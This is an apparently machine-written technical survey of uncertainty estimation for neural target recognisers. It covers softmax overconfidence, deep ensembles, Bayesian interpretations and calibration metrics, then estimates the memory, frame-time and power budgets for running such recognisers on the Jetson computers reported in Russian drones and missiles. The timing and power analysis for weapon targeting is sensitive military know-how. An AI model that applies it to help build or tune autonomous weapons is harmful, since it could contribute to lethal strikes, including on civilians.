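# Deep ensembles and approximate Bayesian uncertainty on the onboard computers of drones and missiles

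## What does it mean for a target recogniser to be uncertain?

Automatic target recognition software detects and classifies military objects, such as vehicles, ships and aircraft, in sensor data such as camera or radar images. Much of the published work concerns synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image from echoes gathered along the path of an aircraft or satellite and works at night and through cloud. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic design, which Lincoln Laboratory proposed in 1993. A pre-screening stage discards the parts of a large scene that clearly hold no target. A discrimination stage then separates real objects from natural clutter that resembles them, and a classification stage assigns what remains to a category or a particular model. Zhou and colleagues judge such a system on its accuracy and on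 whether it can handle new kinds of target and unseen imaging conditions, remain stable under noise and jamming, and run within the memory and power limits of the platform that carries it.

Neural networks now do much of the classifying. A network trained on ten types of vehicle will assign any image to one of those types, often with a high score, even when the image shows something else. Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, Laplace approximations and single-pass ensembles are ways to estimate how far to trust that answer. With a good estimate, a weapon or its operator could decline to act on a doubtful identification, which researchers call abstention. But the estimate takes extra memory, time and energy, and a drone or missile has little of these to spare.

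### Why a high score is weak evidence

A public set of radar images called MSTAR gives an idea of the task. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, used it to test recognisers on ten classes of army vehicle, with 2,747 images for training and 2,425 for testing. One run of an image through a network, a forward pass, turns the pixels into ten raw scores, one per class. A function called softmax then converts the scores $a_1, \dots, a_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

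$$p_k = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{a_j}}$$

Suppose there are only three classes, with scores of 4, 1 and 0. Softmax gives 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 per cent. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 give the same percentages, because only the differences between scores matter. So 93.6 per cent means that the first class fits much better than the other two, but softmax does not measure whether any of the three fits.

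Qendro, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefit of the Doubt*, made the same point and tested it on a small network that sorts motion-sensor readings into six activities, such as cycling and climbing stairs. The network's top probability was high for right answers, wrong answers and random data.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Most image classifiers use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) starts from the fact that such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and applies one linear formula in each. If an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. The gap between one class's score and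 the rest then grows at a constant rate without limit, so the softmax probability for that class approaches 1. Under a mild condition on the network, this happens for almost any starting input.

Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, and Hein and colleagues also measured the effect. Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, gave its top class an average probability of 95 per cent on test photographs from that set. The average was still 80 per cent on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, and 82 per cent on artificial noise.

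Training can inflate the scores on familiar inputs too. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a 5-layer network of an older design with a 110-layer one. The older network's average confidence (the average of its top probabilities) closely matched its accuracy. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. The paper's explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can lower its training loss further by pushing the probabilities of those answers towards 1. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) examined calibration in newer families of model. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, conclude from it that current designs are often better calibrated than the older ones studied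 in much of the literature.

Temperature scaling is a simple repair that divides all the raw scores by a single number, which engineers fit on images held back from training. It leaves the choice of class unchanged and brings the probabilities closer to the real success rate, as long as the inputs resemble the ones used for the fit. It does not prevent overconfidence far from the training data, as Hein and colleagues point out, because a gap between raw scores that grows without limit still does so after division by a constant.

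Softmax confidence still has some value, however. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) cites many published claims that softmax output cannot capture what a model does not know. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, noted that benchmark results did not support such sweeping claims. On a scale where guessing scores 50 per cent and perfect separation of familiar from unfamiliar images scores 100, plain softmax confidence scored between 75 and 99 per cent. Methods designed for the purpose typically added only 1 to 5 points.

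Pearce and colleagues attribute this partly to a filtering effect. A deep network learns to respond to the features that distinguish its own classes. An unfamiliar image usually contains few of these features, or odd combinations of them, so the network responds more weakly and spreads the softmax probabilities more evenly. The filter fails when an unfamiliar image activates the last layer much as a familiar one does, and in their experiments this overlap accounted for more of the failures than runaway extrapolation did. An armoured vehicle of an unlisted type is probably a much harder case than a house number, because it has a hull, tracks and perhaps a turret, like the listed types.

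A threshold on the top probability was once the usual way to reject unknown classes. According to *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), this proved inadequate because the range of things outside the training set is too large to expect low scores across all of it, and because some images, especially those crafted by an adversary, score high without belonging to any known class. For radar images of ships, *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026) keeps the softmax score as a baseline but reports that distance from the training examples, measured in the network's internal features, is a more reliable signal.

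### Changed conditions and unknown objects

Distribution shift is any difference between a network's training data and the data it receives in use. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) lists temperature, illumination, clutter, and the size and shape of objects among the things that vary in the real world.

Radar images of vehicles can count as outliers even when they differ only slightly from the reference images. The reference set in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) consists of simulated images from elevation angles of 16.5 to 17.5 degrees. Measured by distance in the networks' internal features, 1 to 2 per cent of the reference images themselves were outliers. Among simulated images from a wider band, 13.5 to 17.5 degrees, the share was between 45 and 94 per cent, depending on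 the trained network and the setting of the measure. The researchers had also artificially varied the reference images, so the angle may not explain the whole difference. The networks still classified the images from the wider band very well on average, so a system that rejected images at every such shift would discard many correct identifications.

Unlike a known vehicle seen from a new angle, an unknown object has no correct answer among the recogniser's classes. Gawlikowski and colleagues give the example of a network for telling cats from dogs that receives a picture of a bird. Similarly, if a recogniser for ten army vehicles receives the radar image of a bus, softmax has to divide 100 per cent of the probability among those ten, so every possible answer is wrong. An unknown object is one kind of out-of-distribution input, which is any input unlike the training data.

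Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in a prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data. Pearce and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that reads handwritten digits. Its uncertainty is aleatoric when a stroke is halfway between a 1 and a 7, which any reader would find ambiguous, and epistemic when it is shown a clear picture of a shirt, because the training set contains nothing like it. For a target recogniser, a distant vehicle that covers a handful of pixels causes aleatoric uncertainty, and the bus causes epistemic uncertainty.

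The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. A closer or sharper image may settle an ambiguous case, but a sharper image of the bus still leaves the recogniser to choose among the same ten wrong labels. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention, however, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the type of model and the features it receives.

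### Averaging over plausible networks

A trained network is one setting of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Many other settings would fit the same training data about as well. They tend to agree on inputs like those in the training set, and elsewhere nothing forces them to. The Bayesian approach puts this to use. It starts from a prior distribution over the weights $w$, updates it on the training data $D$ by Bayes' rule to get a posterior distribution $p(w \mid D)$, and averages the predictions of all possible networks, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

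$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m)$$

Here $x$ is the input and $y$ the class. The result is the predictive distribution, which gives the class probabilities averaged over several plausible networks. The posterior can be computed exactly only for the simplest networks, so in practice the average on the right, over $M$ sampled networks or "members", approximates the integral. Ye and colleagues use the same approximation for their radar recogniser.

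The four families of methods differ mainly in how they produce the plausible networks. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starts. Monte Carlo dropout runs a single network repeatedly, switching off random units each time. A Laplace approximation places a bell-shaped distribution over the weights of one trained network, centred on their trained values, with its spread estimated from the curvature of the loss. A single-pass ensemble holds several partly shared members inside one network and computes all their predictions in one batched run.

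Once there are several predictions for the same image, two quantities summarise them. Write $p_m$ for the class probabilities from member $m$ and $\bar p$ for their average. Predictive entropy measures the total uncertainty:

$$H[\bar p] = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar p_k \log_2 \bar p_k$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum when all classes are equally likely, which is 1 bit for two classes and about 3.3 bits for ten. It rises for a blurred image and for an unknown object alike, so it cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Mutual information is the usual attempt to do so:

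$$I = H[\bar p] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]$$

The subtracted term is the average entropy of the individual members' predictions, and it estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder comes from differences between the members and estimates epistemic uncertainty. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes mutual information as the reduction in uncertainty about the label from knowing the model's parameters. This is a Bayesian quantity because its definition treats the parameters as random.

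An example with two members and two classes, tank and truck, shows what the subtraction does. Each pair of figures gives the percentages for the two classes, in that order.

| Member A | Member B | Average | Predictive entropy (bits) | Mean entropy of members (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 99/1 | 1/99 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
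| 70/30 | 30/70 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 99/1 | 99/1 | 99/1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

When both members give 50/50, the entropy of their average is 1 bit and they don't disagree. The image is ambiguous, and every plausible network treats it that way. When one member gives 99/1 and the other 1/99, the average is still 50/50 and its entropy is still 1 bit. But each member's own entropy is only $-0.99\log_2 0.99 - 0.01\log_2 0.01 \approx 0.08$ bits, which leaves about 0.92 bits of mutual information. In this case the training data don't determine the answer, and the networks have learned different ones. Someone who saw only the averaged probabilities couldn't tell the two cases apart.

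If both members of the ensemble assign 99% to the wrong class and 1% to the correct one, truck, entropy and mutual information are both close to zero. No calculation on the members' outputs can reveal a mistake they all share. The ensemble's usefulness on unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on whether plausible networks actually disagree about them.

### Faults in the standard measure

The members at 70/30 and 30/70 rank different vehicles first, yet their mutual information is only 0.12 bits. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, treat this sort of behaviour as a general defect of the measure. Statisticians often represent complete ignorance about a probability by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. One would expect epistemic uncertainty to be greatest in that case, but mutual information is only about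 0.28 bits. It reaches a full bit for someone who is sure that the probability is either exactly 0 or exactly 1 but does not know which, although that person knows a good deal more. Wimmer and colleagues add that deep ensembles seldom have more than five to ten members, so they sample the plausible networks only coarsely.

Epistemic uncertainty is harder to estimate when the sensor is noisy. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites evidence that existing estimators perform almost at random when the inputs are appreciably ambiguous. Many standard benchmarks use photographs with little ambiguity. Radar images are full of speckle, a grainy interference pattern, so good results on photographs may not carry over to radar.

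*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) disputes the definition of epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data can reduce. In its example, all the training data come from one condition, where the labels are coin flips, and a hidden fact fixes the label in a second condition, from which there are no data. Mutual information at the second condition stays at 1 bit however much data is added from the first, but a single observation from the second reduces it to zero. More training data therefore reduces epistemic uncertainty only if it comes from the relevant condition. For example, a target recogniser will not learn how vehicles look under snow from another ten thousand images of the same vehicles in summer.

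Young also proves that disagreement within an ensemble can have little to do with real ignorance. If training leads every member to the same predictor, disagreement shrinks to zero while the ignorance remains. In the experiments, disagreement fell by three orders of magnitude while the true uncertainty stayed the same. If the members instead fit a fixed dataset exactly, their disagreement is noise left over from the random starts, and a training setting determines its scale. The proofs concern idealised cases and do not show that ensembles fail on real images, but they do show that disagreement cannot be assumed to measure ignorance. Its usefulness has to be established by tests on inputs known to be unfamiliar.

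### Scoring an uncertainty estimate

Calibration is how closely a network's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Out of 100 predictions made with 80 per cent confidence, 80 should be correct. Researchers mostly use four measures to report calibration and the network's ability to pick out unfamiliar inputs.

- Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, $\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b|$, where $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions fall in bin $b$; 0 is perfect.
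- Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class, summed or averaged over the test set; lower is better, and a confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
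- FPR95, the false positive rate at 95 per cent detection, is the share of negative cases that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of the positive ones; lower is better.

Papers differ over whether the familiar or the unfamiliar inputs count as "positive" in FPR95, so figures from two papers are not always comparable.

A recogniser can have a low ECE without producing useful scores. If it gives 50 per cent to every answer and is right half the time, its ECE is zero, but its scores don't help tell good identifications from bad ones. Gillis and Trappenberg also warn that calibration on familiar data only weakly predicts behaviour under distribution shift.

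AUROC can also mislead, because it averages over every possible threshold, while a fielded system must use one. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a seemingly respectable AUROC of 0.85 against house numbers. But at the threshold where it accepted 95 per cent of the familiar photographs, it also accepted 78 per cent of the house numbers.

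## How much computing do drones and missiles leave for uncertainty?

Uncertainty methods that make several predictions per image have to run on the computing power that a weapon's navigation, video processing and tracking leave free. Armed forces and manufacturers rarely publish details of these onboard computers, so much of the public evidence comes from Russian weapons that Ukrainian investigators have recovered and taken apart.

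### Computers found in Russian weapons

The V2U is a Russian loitering munition, a propeller-driven drone that can search for a target and then dive into it. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates its first known combat use to February 2025 and reports a 2.9-kilogram warhead. Ukrainian military intelligence published a list of the V2U's components on 9 June 2025. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quotes the agency as claiming that the drone can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". The agency also identified its computer as a Chinese Leetop A203 with an NVIDIA Jetson Orin module, though Long War Journal lists the Leetop board as an A603.

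Jetson Orin is a family of small computers that put an ordinary processor, a graphics processor (GPU) and memory on one board. The GPU does thousands of simple calculations at once, which suits neural networks. War & Sanctions' *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025), added to Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's component database in June 2025, lists a Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit in a version of the Shahed attack drone. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* (2026), published on 12 August 2026, reports a Jetson in the S-71 Monochrome, a new air-launched cruise missile. OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* identifies the missile's module as a Jetson Orin NX with 16 GB of memory.

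The source of these findings is a party to the war and uses them to argue for tighter sanctions. But NVIDIA did not dispute the identification in its reply, which HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* prints in full. The company said that it does not sell the modules in Russia or design them for military use, and that many resellers offer second-hand ones. Many companies that develop AI for defence also use Jetson computers, including Helsing and Skydio, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*.

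A Jetson in the wreckage shows that the weapon had the hardware to run a neural network, but not what software it ran. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine says only that the module in the S-71 "may indicate" the use of AI. In the V2U, the Jetson could also be used for navigation. Ukrainian intelligence thinks the drone finds its way by comparing camera footage with stored pictures of the terrain, and Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* takes its single GPS module as a sign that its designers no longer relied on satellite navigation under Ukrainian jamming. If the Jetson does the comparing, target recognition has to share the module's computing power with navigation.

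Strikes are hard to interpret too. According to the Long War Journal, the Ukrainian specialist Serhii Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us attacked vehicles near a parcel office, and people at a market, in the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025. If these were civilians and the drones selected them unaided, the recogniser may have been unable to tell civilian from military targets. Or its developers may have set it to treat civilian vehicles as legitimate targets, since soldiers on both sides often drive them. An uncertainty estimate might help with the first problem, but it would not change a deliberate setting. The published findings do not show whether any of these weapons estimates its uncertainty.

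### What the modules provide

The name "Jetson Orin" covers a wide range of computers. NVIDIA publishes these figures for the current modules:

| Module | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Power settings (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano 4GB | 4 | 51 | 7–25 |
| Orin Nano 8GB | 8 | 102 | 7–25 |
| Orin NX | 8 or 16 | 102 | 10–40 |
| AGX Orin | 32 or 64 | 205 | 15–60 |
| AGX Orin Industrial | 64 | 205 | 15–75 |

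Bandwidth is the rate at which the chips can move data in and out of memory. The Nano and NX modules measure about 70 by 45 millimetres and the AGX modules 100 by 87, not counting any cooling hardware. *Roofline Model for UAVs* (2022) points out that a drone's size limits the weight of every component on it, so a small drone has to use a less powerful computer.

NVIDIA (2026) has announced the Orin Nano 2 for the first half of 2027. Like the current Orin Nano, it has 8 GB of memory, and NVIDIA expects it to match the current model's performance while using 40 per cent less power. According to JetsonHacks' *Jetson Orin Nano 2* (2026), it can draw up to 40 watts, and its memory bandwidth rises only from 102 to 120 GB per second.

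Four limits determine how many extra predictions such a module can make: memory capacity, time per frame, power and heat.

### Memory capacity

A deep ensemble of five networks stores five sets of weights, while Monte Carlo dropout stores one. For small recognisers, the difference hardly matters on a Jetson. In *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems*, Swami and Chougule (2026) ran MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, on a Jetson Orin Nano. The compiled network took up 7.5 MB, so five would need about 38 MB, or half a per cent of the memory on an 8 GB module. The operating system, video frames, intermediate results and any stored maps also need memory, but five networks each ten times as large would still occupy less than 5 per cent.

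A large model with four billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 8 GB by itself, so an Orin Nano cannot hold an ensemble of such models in memory.

### Time per frame

The best public timings for this purpose come from farming. In *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture*, Dimitrovski, Spasev and colleagues (2026) ran a small object detector, YOLO26s, on an 8 GB Orin Nano at its highest power setting to find apples, mangoes, blueberries and strawberries. The detector resizes every picture to 640 by 640 pixels, so a forward pass took nearly the same time whatever the picture showed, between 6.16 and 6.18 milliseconds (ms).

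A camera recording 30 frames a second delivers a new frame every 33.3 ms. At 6.17 ms per pass, five separately trained detectors run one after another take about 31 ms, which just fits within that interval. Thirty dropout passes take about 185 ms, during which the camera delivers five more frames.

These figures depend heavily on the software. The 6.2 ms pass used 16-bit numbers and TensorRT, NVIDIA's tool for compiling trained networks to run fast on its chips. In PyTorch, the software researchers usually train networks in, the same detector took about 29 ms on the same module. Someone who knows only which module a weapon carried could misjudge how fast it ran the detector by a factor of almost five. Computing with 8-bit numbers instead (quantisation) made the detector less accurate and no faster in the test.

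The size of the network also matters. In the classic staged recogniser, the classifier processes only a small cut-out of the scene, so it can be much faster than a detector that searches the whole picture. Swami and Chougule measured an average time of 1.23 ms for MobileNetV2 with images of 224 by 224 pixels. The table multiplies each of the three measured times by the number of passes and excludes any other work.

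| Passes, one after another | Detector in TensorRT (ms) | Detector in PyTorch (ms) | Small classifier in TensorRT (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 29 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 31 | 145 | 6.1 |
| 30 | 185 | 870 | 37 |

An ensemble of five small classifiers takes about as long as one run of the detector. However, the classifiers must run on each candidate, so six vehicles in view would bring the time back to 37 ms.

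Preparing the image and turning the network's output into a list of objects also take time. Dimitrovski and colleagues measured 13.4 to 15.0 ms for the whole process, 7 to 9 ms more than the forward pass alone. If a system did this extra work only once per frame, five detectors would need 38 to 40 ms and miss the 33 ms deadline. Four would take 32 to 33.5 ms, which is borderline, and three would fit. Merging the detectors' lists would add a little more time.

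Other tasks also use the chip. In the complete fruit-counting system, the detector stage took 16 to 19 ms per frame, and the software that tracks each fruit between frames took 15 to 19 ms. The stages work on different frames at the same time, so the system could process 45 to 54 frames a second. Running it at 30 frames a second would leave 11 to 15 ms per frame, enough for about two more forward passes if they don't slow anything else down. A drone that also matches terrain on the same module would have less spare time.

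Batching can shorten the time needed for repeated predictions. A GPU that processes several inputs together can read the weights from memory once for all of them and use calculating units that would otherwise be idle. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) reports times for a robot-control model on a Jetson Orin. One input took 310 ms, a batch of five took 362 ms, or about 17 per cent longer, and a batch of twenty took 677 ms. Dropout passes can benefit because they all use the same stored weights, and 185 ms is then closer to an upper limit than to an expected time. Ordinary batching does not help five separately trained networks, because each has its own weights. It may also save less time on a fruit detector, which is far smaller than the robot model, because a small network processing a full-size picture may already keep the GPU busy.

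### The slowest frame

Que, Liu and Yao (2026) point out in *FALCON* that self-driving car software that brakes for a pedestrian has to finish before the deadline on every frame, so a low average time is not enough. They timed an image network for 100,000 frames on several computers. On a Jetson Orin NX, the slowest frame took between 1.1 and 4.4 times as long as the median one, depending on the power setting and the run. Every frame used the same input, so the variation must have come from the computer. They name four general causes: how such chips schedule work, interruptions by the operating system, throttling (automatic slowing when a chip gets hot) and competition between tasks.

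The worst time per frame kept rising the longer the test ran. At 30 frames a second, a 56-minute flight produces about 100,000 frames, so a benchmark of a few hundred will probably understate how long its slowest frame takes.

Running five fruit detectors takes 31 ms, which leaves a margin of 8 per cent, so a frame that took 1.1 times its usual time would be late. If one of the five passes took 4.4 times its usual time, the total would be 52 ms, and if throttling slowed all five that much, the total would be 136 ms.

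Swami and Chougule saw similar delays on the smaller Orin Nano. MobileNetV2 averaged 1.23 ms, but the slowest of 500 runs took 3.9 ms. When another program put a light load on the memory, the average rose only to 1.47 ms, but the slowest of 2,000 runs took 6.8 ms. The likely reason is that the processor and GPU of an Orin Nano share one memory and compete for access to it, as *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) describes. So extra passes for uncertainty and navigation software on the same module may delay each other.

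Timing logs can miss such problems. Swami and Chougule checked the module's log against an external instrument that recorded an electrical pulse for each run. In three tests with heavy writing to storage, the log listed all 100 runs as complete, but some or all of the pulses were missing from the instrument's recording. They could not determine the cause, and in one test the recording equipment may have been at fault.

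Que and colleagues handle late frames with a watchdog, a small routine that sends the previous result, marked as stale, when a new one is not ready in time. A pedestrian who first appears in the late frame is missing from that result. A reused uncertainty estimate would have the same weakness, because the system would be judging a new object by a score computed before the object came into view.

### Power and heat

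Dimitrovski and colleagues measured 6.1 watts for the idle module and about 12 watts with the TensorRT detector running continuously. Each image used roughly 0.084 joules on top of the idle power, so 30 images a second add 2.5 watts. Running five detectors in turn would keep the module busy almost all the time and raise its power use to 12 watts or somewhat more, perhaps 4 watts above that of a single detector. If the operator has set a lower power limit, the chip slows down and each frame takes longer.

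A few watts matter little to a medium-sized quadcopter. *MAVBench* (2019) reports that the rotors used most of the battery power measured on a 3DR Solo in flight. *The Role of Compute in Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2019) likewise found that computing used a small part. Slow computing can add more to a drone's energy use than the computer itself consumes, because the drone flies for longer while it waits for results. In a *MAVBench* task that involved mapping the surroundings, processing five times as fast cut the drone's total energy use by almost a factor of four. This result would apply to target recognition only if the drone had to slow down or circle while it waited for an identification. A winged drone like the V2U needs less power to stay up than a quadcopter of the same weight, so computing would take a larger share.

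The smallest drones' batteries are too small for this class of computer. *Roofline Model for UAVs* lists a battery of 3,830 milliampere-hours for a small quadcopter and 240 for a palm-sized one. At the 3.7 volts of a single lithium cell, the smaller battery holds about 0.9 watt-hours. A Jetson drawing 12 watts would empty it in under five minutes, even if the rotors used no power.

Nearly all the power that a computer draws turns into heat. The fruit detector's module stayed between 51 and 54 °C, but it had a fan, and each run lasted only a minute and started at around 50 °C. Those temperatures are therefore little help in predicting how hot the module would get during an hour in a closed fuselage in summer. Poor cooling also makes computations take longer, because a module slows down when it overheats.

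A drone that carries an Orin module and checks every camera frame will probably run short of time per frame before it reaches any other limit. Low power settings and heat make the time limit tighter. Memory is seldom a problem for small networks.

Much less is known about missiles. A missile's seeker is the sensor and electronics that find and follow the target. The August 2026 statement by Defence Intelligence of Ukraine mentions parts from the active homing seeker of the Kinzhal, an air-launched ballistic missile, and from a seeker that lets Geran-2 drones home in on radar stations. It gives no processor speed, memory size or power consumption for either, and does not link the Jetson in the S-71 to a seeker. Without such figures, outsiders cannot work out how many forward passes a seeker could run.

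Missiles fly faster than drones, which is a reason to expect them to have less time for computation. At 250 metres per second, about three quarters of the speed of sound, a missile travels 8 metres during five detector passes and 46 metres during thirty. A drone at 20 metres per second travels 0.6 and 3.7 metres. A few extra watts are probably trivial next to the power that propels a cruise missile. Heat could be a smaller or larger problem on a missile than on a drone, because a short flight may end before the electronics get hot, but a sealed body at high speed is hard to cool.

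## How does a deep ensemble produce uncertainty, and must it cost several networks?

A deep ensemble is the easiest of the four methods to explain, but it usually needs the most computing resources to run. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed it as a simpler alternative to approximate Bayesian methods, and it is still the standard against which researchers judge methods that need fewer resources.

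### Training, averaging and disagreement

For a classifier, the procedure has four steps.

1. The designers choose a loss that is a "proper scoring rule", which means that its average is lowest when the network reports the true probabilities. The usual loss for classifiers, the negative log-likelihood, already qualifies.
2. They create several networks of the same design and give each one different random starting weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks as a default.
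3. Each network trains on the full training set, with the images in its own random order. The networks exchange nothing, so they can train at the same time on different machines.
4. In use, every network processes the same image, and the software averages their class probabilities with equal weights.

The first step deals with ambiguous images. If 70 per cent of the vehicles that appear as a certain kind of blur are tanks, a network gets the lowest average loss by answering 70 per cent, not 99. The differences between the networks then serve as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measure them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. They add up the divergence of each member's probabilities $p_m$ from the average $\bar p$:

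$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p) = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{m,k}\log\frac{p_{m,k}}{\bar p_k} = M\Big(H[\bar p] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]\Big)$$

The expression in the large brackets is the mutual information, so this measure is simply the mutual information multiplied by the number of members.

Older ensembles often used bagging, which trains each member on a random sample drawn from the training set with replacement. Some images are drawn more than once and others not at all, so each sample contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct images, or about 1,740 of the 2,747 in the MSTAR training set. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse, because random starting weights and shuffling already produced enough variety and deep networks benefit from more data.

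One test of deep ensembles on unknown objects used networks trained on handwritten digits and showed them letters. The entropy of the averaged prediction on letters rose as the ensemble grew. The networks agreed most on the letter "I", which resembles the digit 1 much as an unlisted armoured vehicle resembles the listed ones.

### Why separate runs reach different solutions

The loss is like the height of a landscape in which each point is one setting of the weights. Training starts at a random point and moves downhill until it settles in a low basin. The landscape has many basins, so training from another starting point usually leads to a different basin.

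Networks with different weights can still make the same predictions. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the predictions. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, therefore compared the networks' predictions. They found that copies of a network saved at different times in one training run gave largely the same answers. Networks from different random starts reached similar accuracy but differed much more in which images they got wrong.

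The gap was also large on unfamiliar images. Fort and colleagues trained networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, then showed them house numbers and measured how far their predictions diverged. The divergence was 0.384 for separately started networks, 0.153 for copies from a single run, and between 0.034 and 0.155 for three ways of sampling networks from the neighbourhood of one solution. Averaging networks that all give nearly the same answer does little to correct an overconfident one, so this difference is the main argument for training the networks in separate runs.

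The runs differ only in their starting weights and the order of the images. When Fort and colleagues varied these one at a time, both produced disagreement, but the starting weights produced more.

Training the members to differ more does not reliably improve an ensemble. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* covers nearly 600 ensembles trained with methods that sacrifice some of each member's accuracy to make the members more varied. These methods could help ensembles of small networks, but they harmed ensembles of the large networks that practitioners mostly use.

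### Is a deep ensemble Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their method non-Bayesian. Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, worked out the assumptions under which it is an approximate Bayesian method after all. They considered networks that predict numbers rather than classes and that train with a penalty on large weights. Minimising the loss plus this penalty amounts to searching for a peak of the posterior distribution, if the prior is a bell curve centred on zero. Each trained member $\hat w_m$ is then a peak, and the ensemble replaces the whole posterior with equal spikes at those peaks:

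$$p(w \mid D) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\delta(w-\hat w_m)$$

The symbol $\delta$ stands for a distribution with all its probability at one point. Averaging predictions over these spikes gives exactly the ensemble's average.

The approximation is crude because real peaks have width. The ensemble ignores the many settings close to $\hat w_m$ that also fit the data. Hoffmann and Elster warn that this can seriously understate epistemic uncertainty, and they correct for it by giving each spike a width. McAfee and Barnes (2025) point out in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* that even an infinitely large ensemble would not converge to the true posterior, because its members sit only at peaks.

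*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) gives another Bayesian interpretation, in which the prior is learned from the data instead of fixed beforehand. Empirical Bayes chooses the prior under which the observed data are most probable on average. If the prior can take any shape, the best choice puts all its probability on the weights that fit the data best, so the result is again a set of spikes. This places deep ensembles within a recognised family of methods. But a prior fitted to the training images contains no independent information about snow, camouflage or an unlisted vehicle, so the argument gives no extra reason to trust the ensemble in those cases.

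A frequentist account asks how much the predictions would vary if someone repeated the whole process of collecting data and training. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* imitates this with the bootstrap. The method gives the training examples random weights, retrains the network many times and calculates the mutual information across the results. The paper proves that, with enough data, this estimate approaches the Bayesian one. It then splits the estimate into two parts:

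$$I_{\text{bootstrap}} = I_{\text{data}} + I_{\text{training}}$$

The first part comes from the choice of data and the second from randomness in training, such as the starting weights. A deep ensemble trains every network on the same data, so it measures only the second part. The second part was larger in the paper's experiments, which would explain why ensembles work well without measuring the first.

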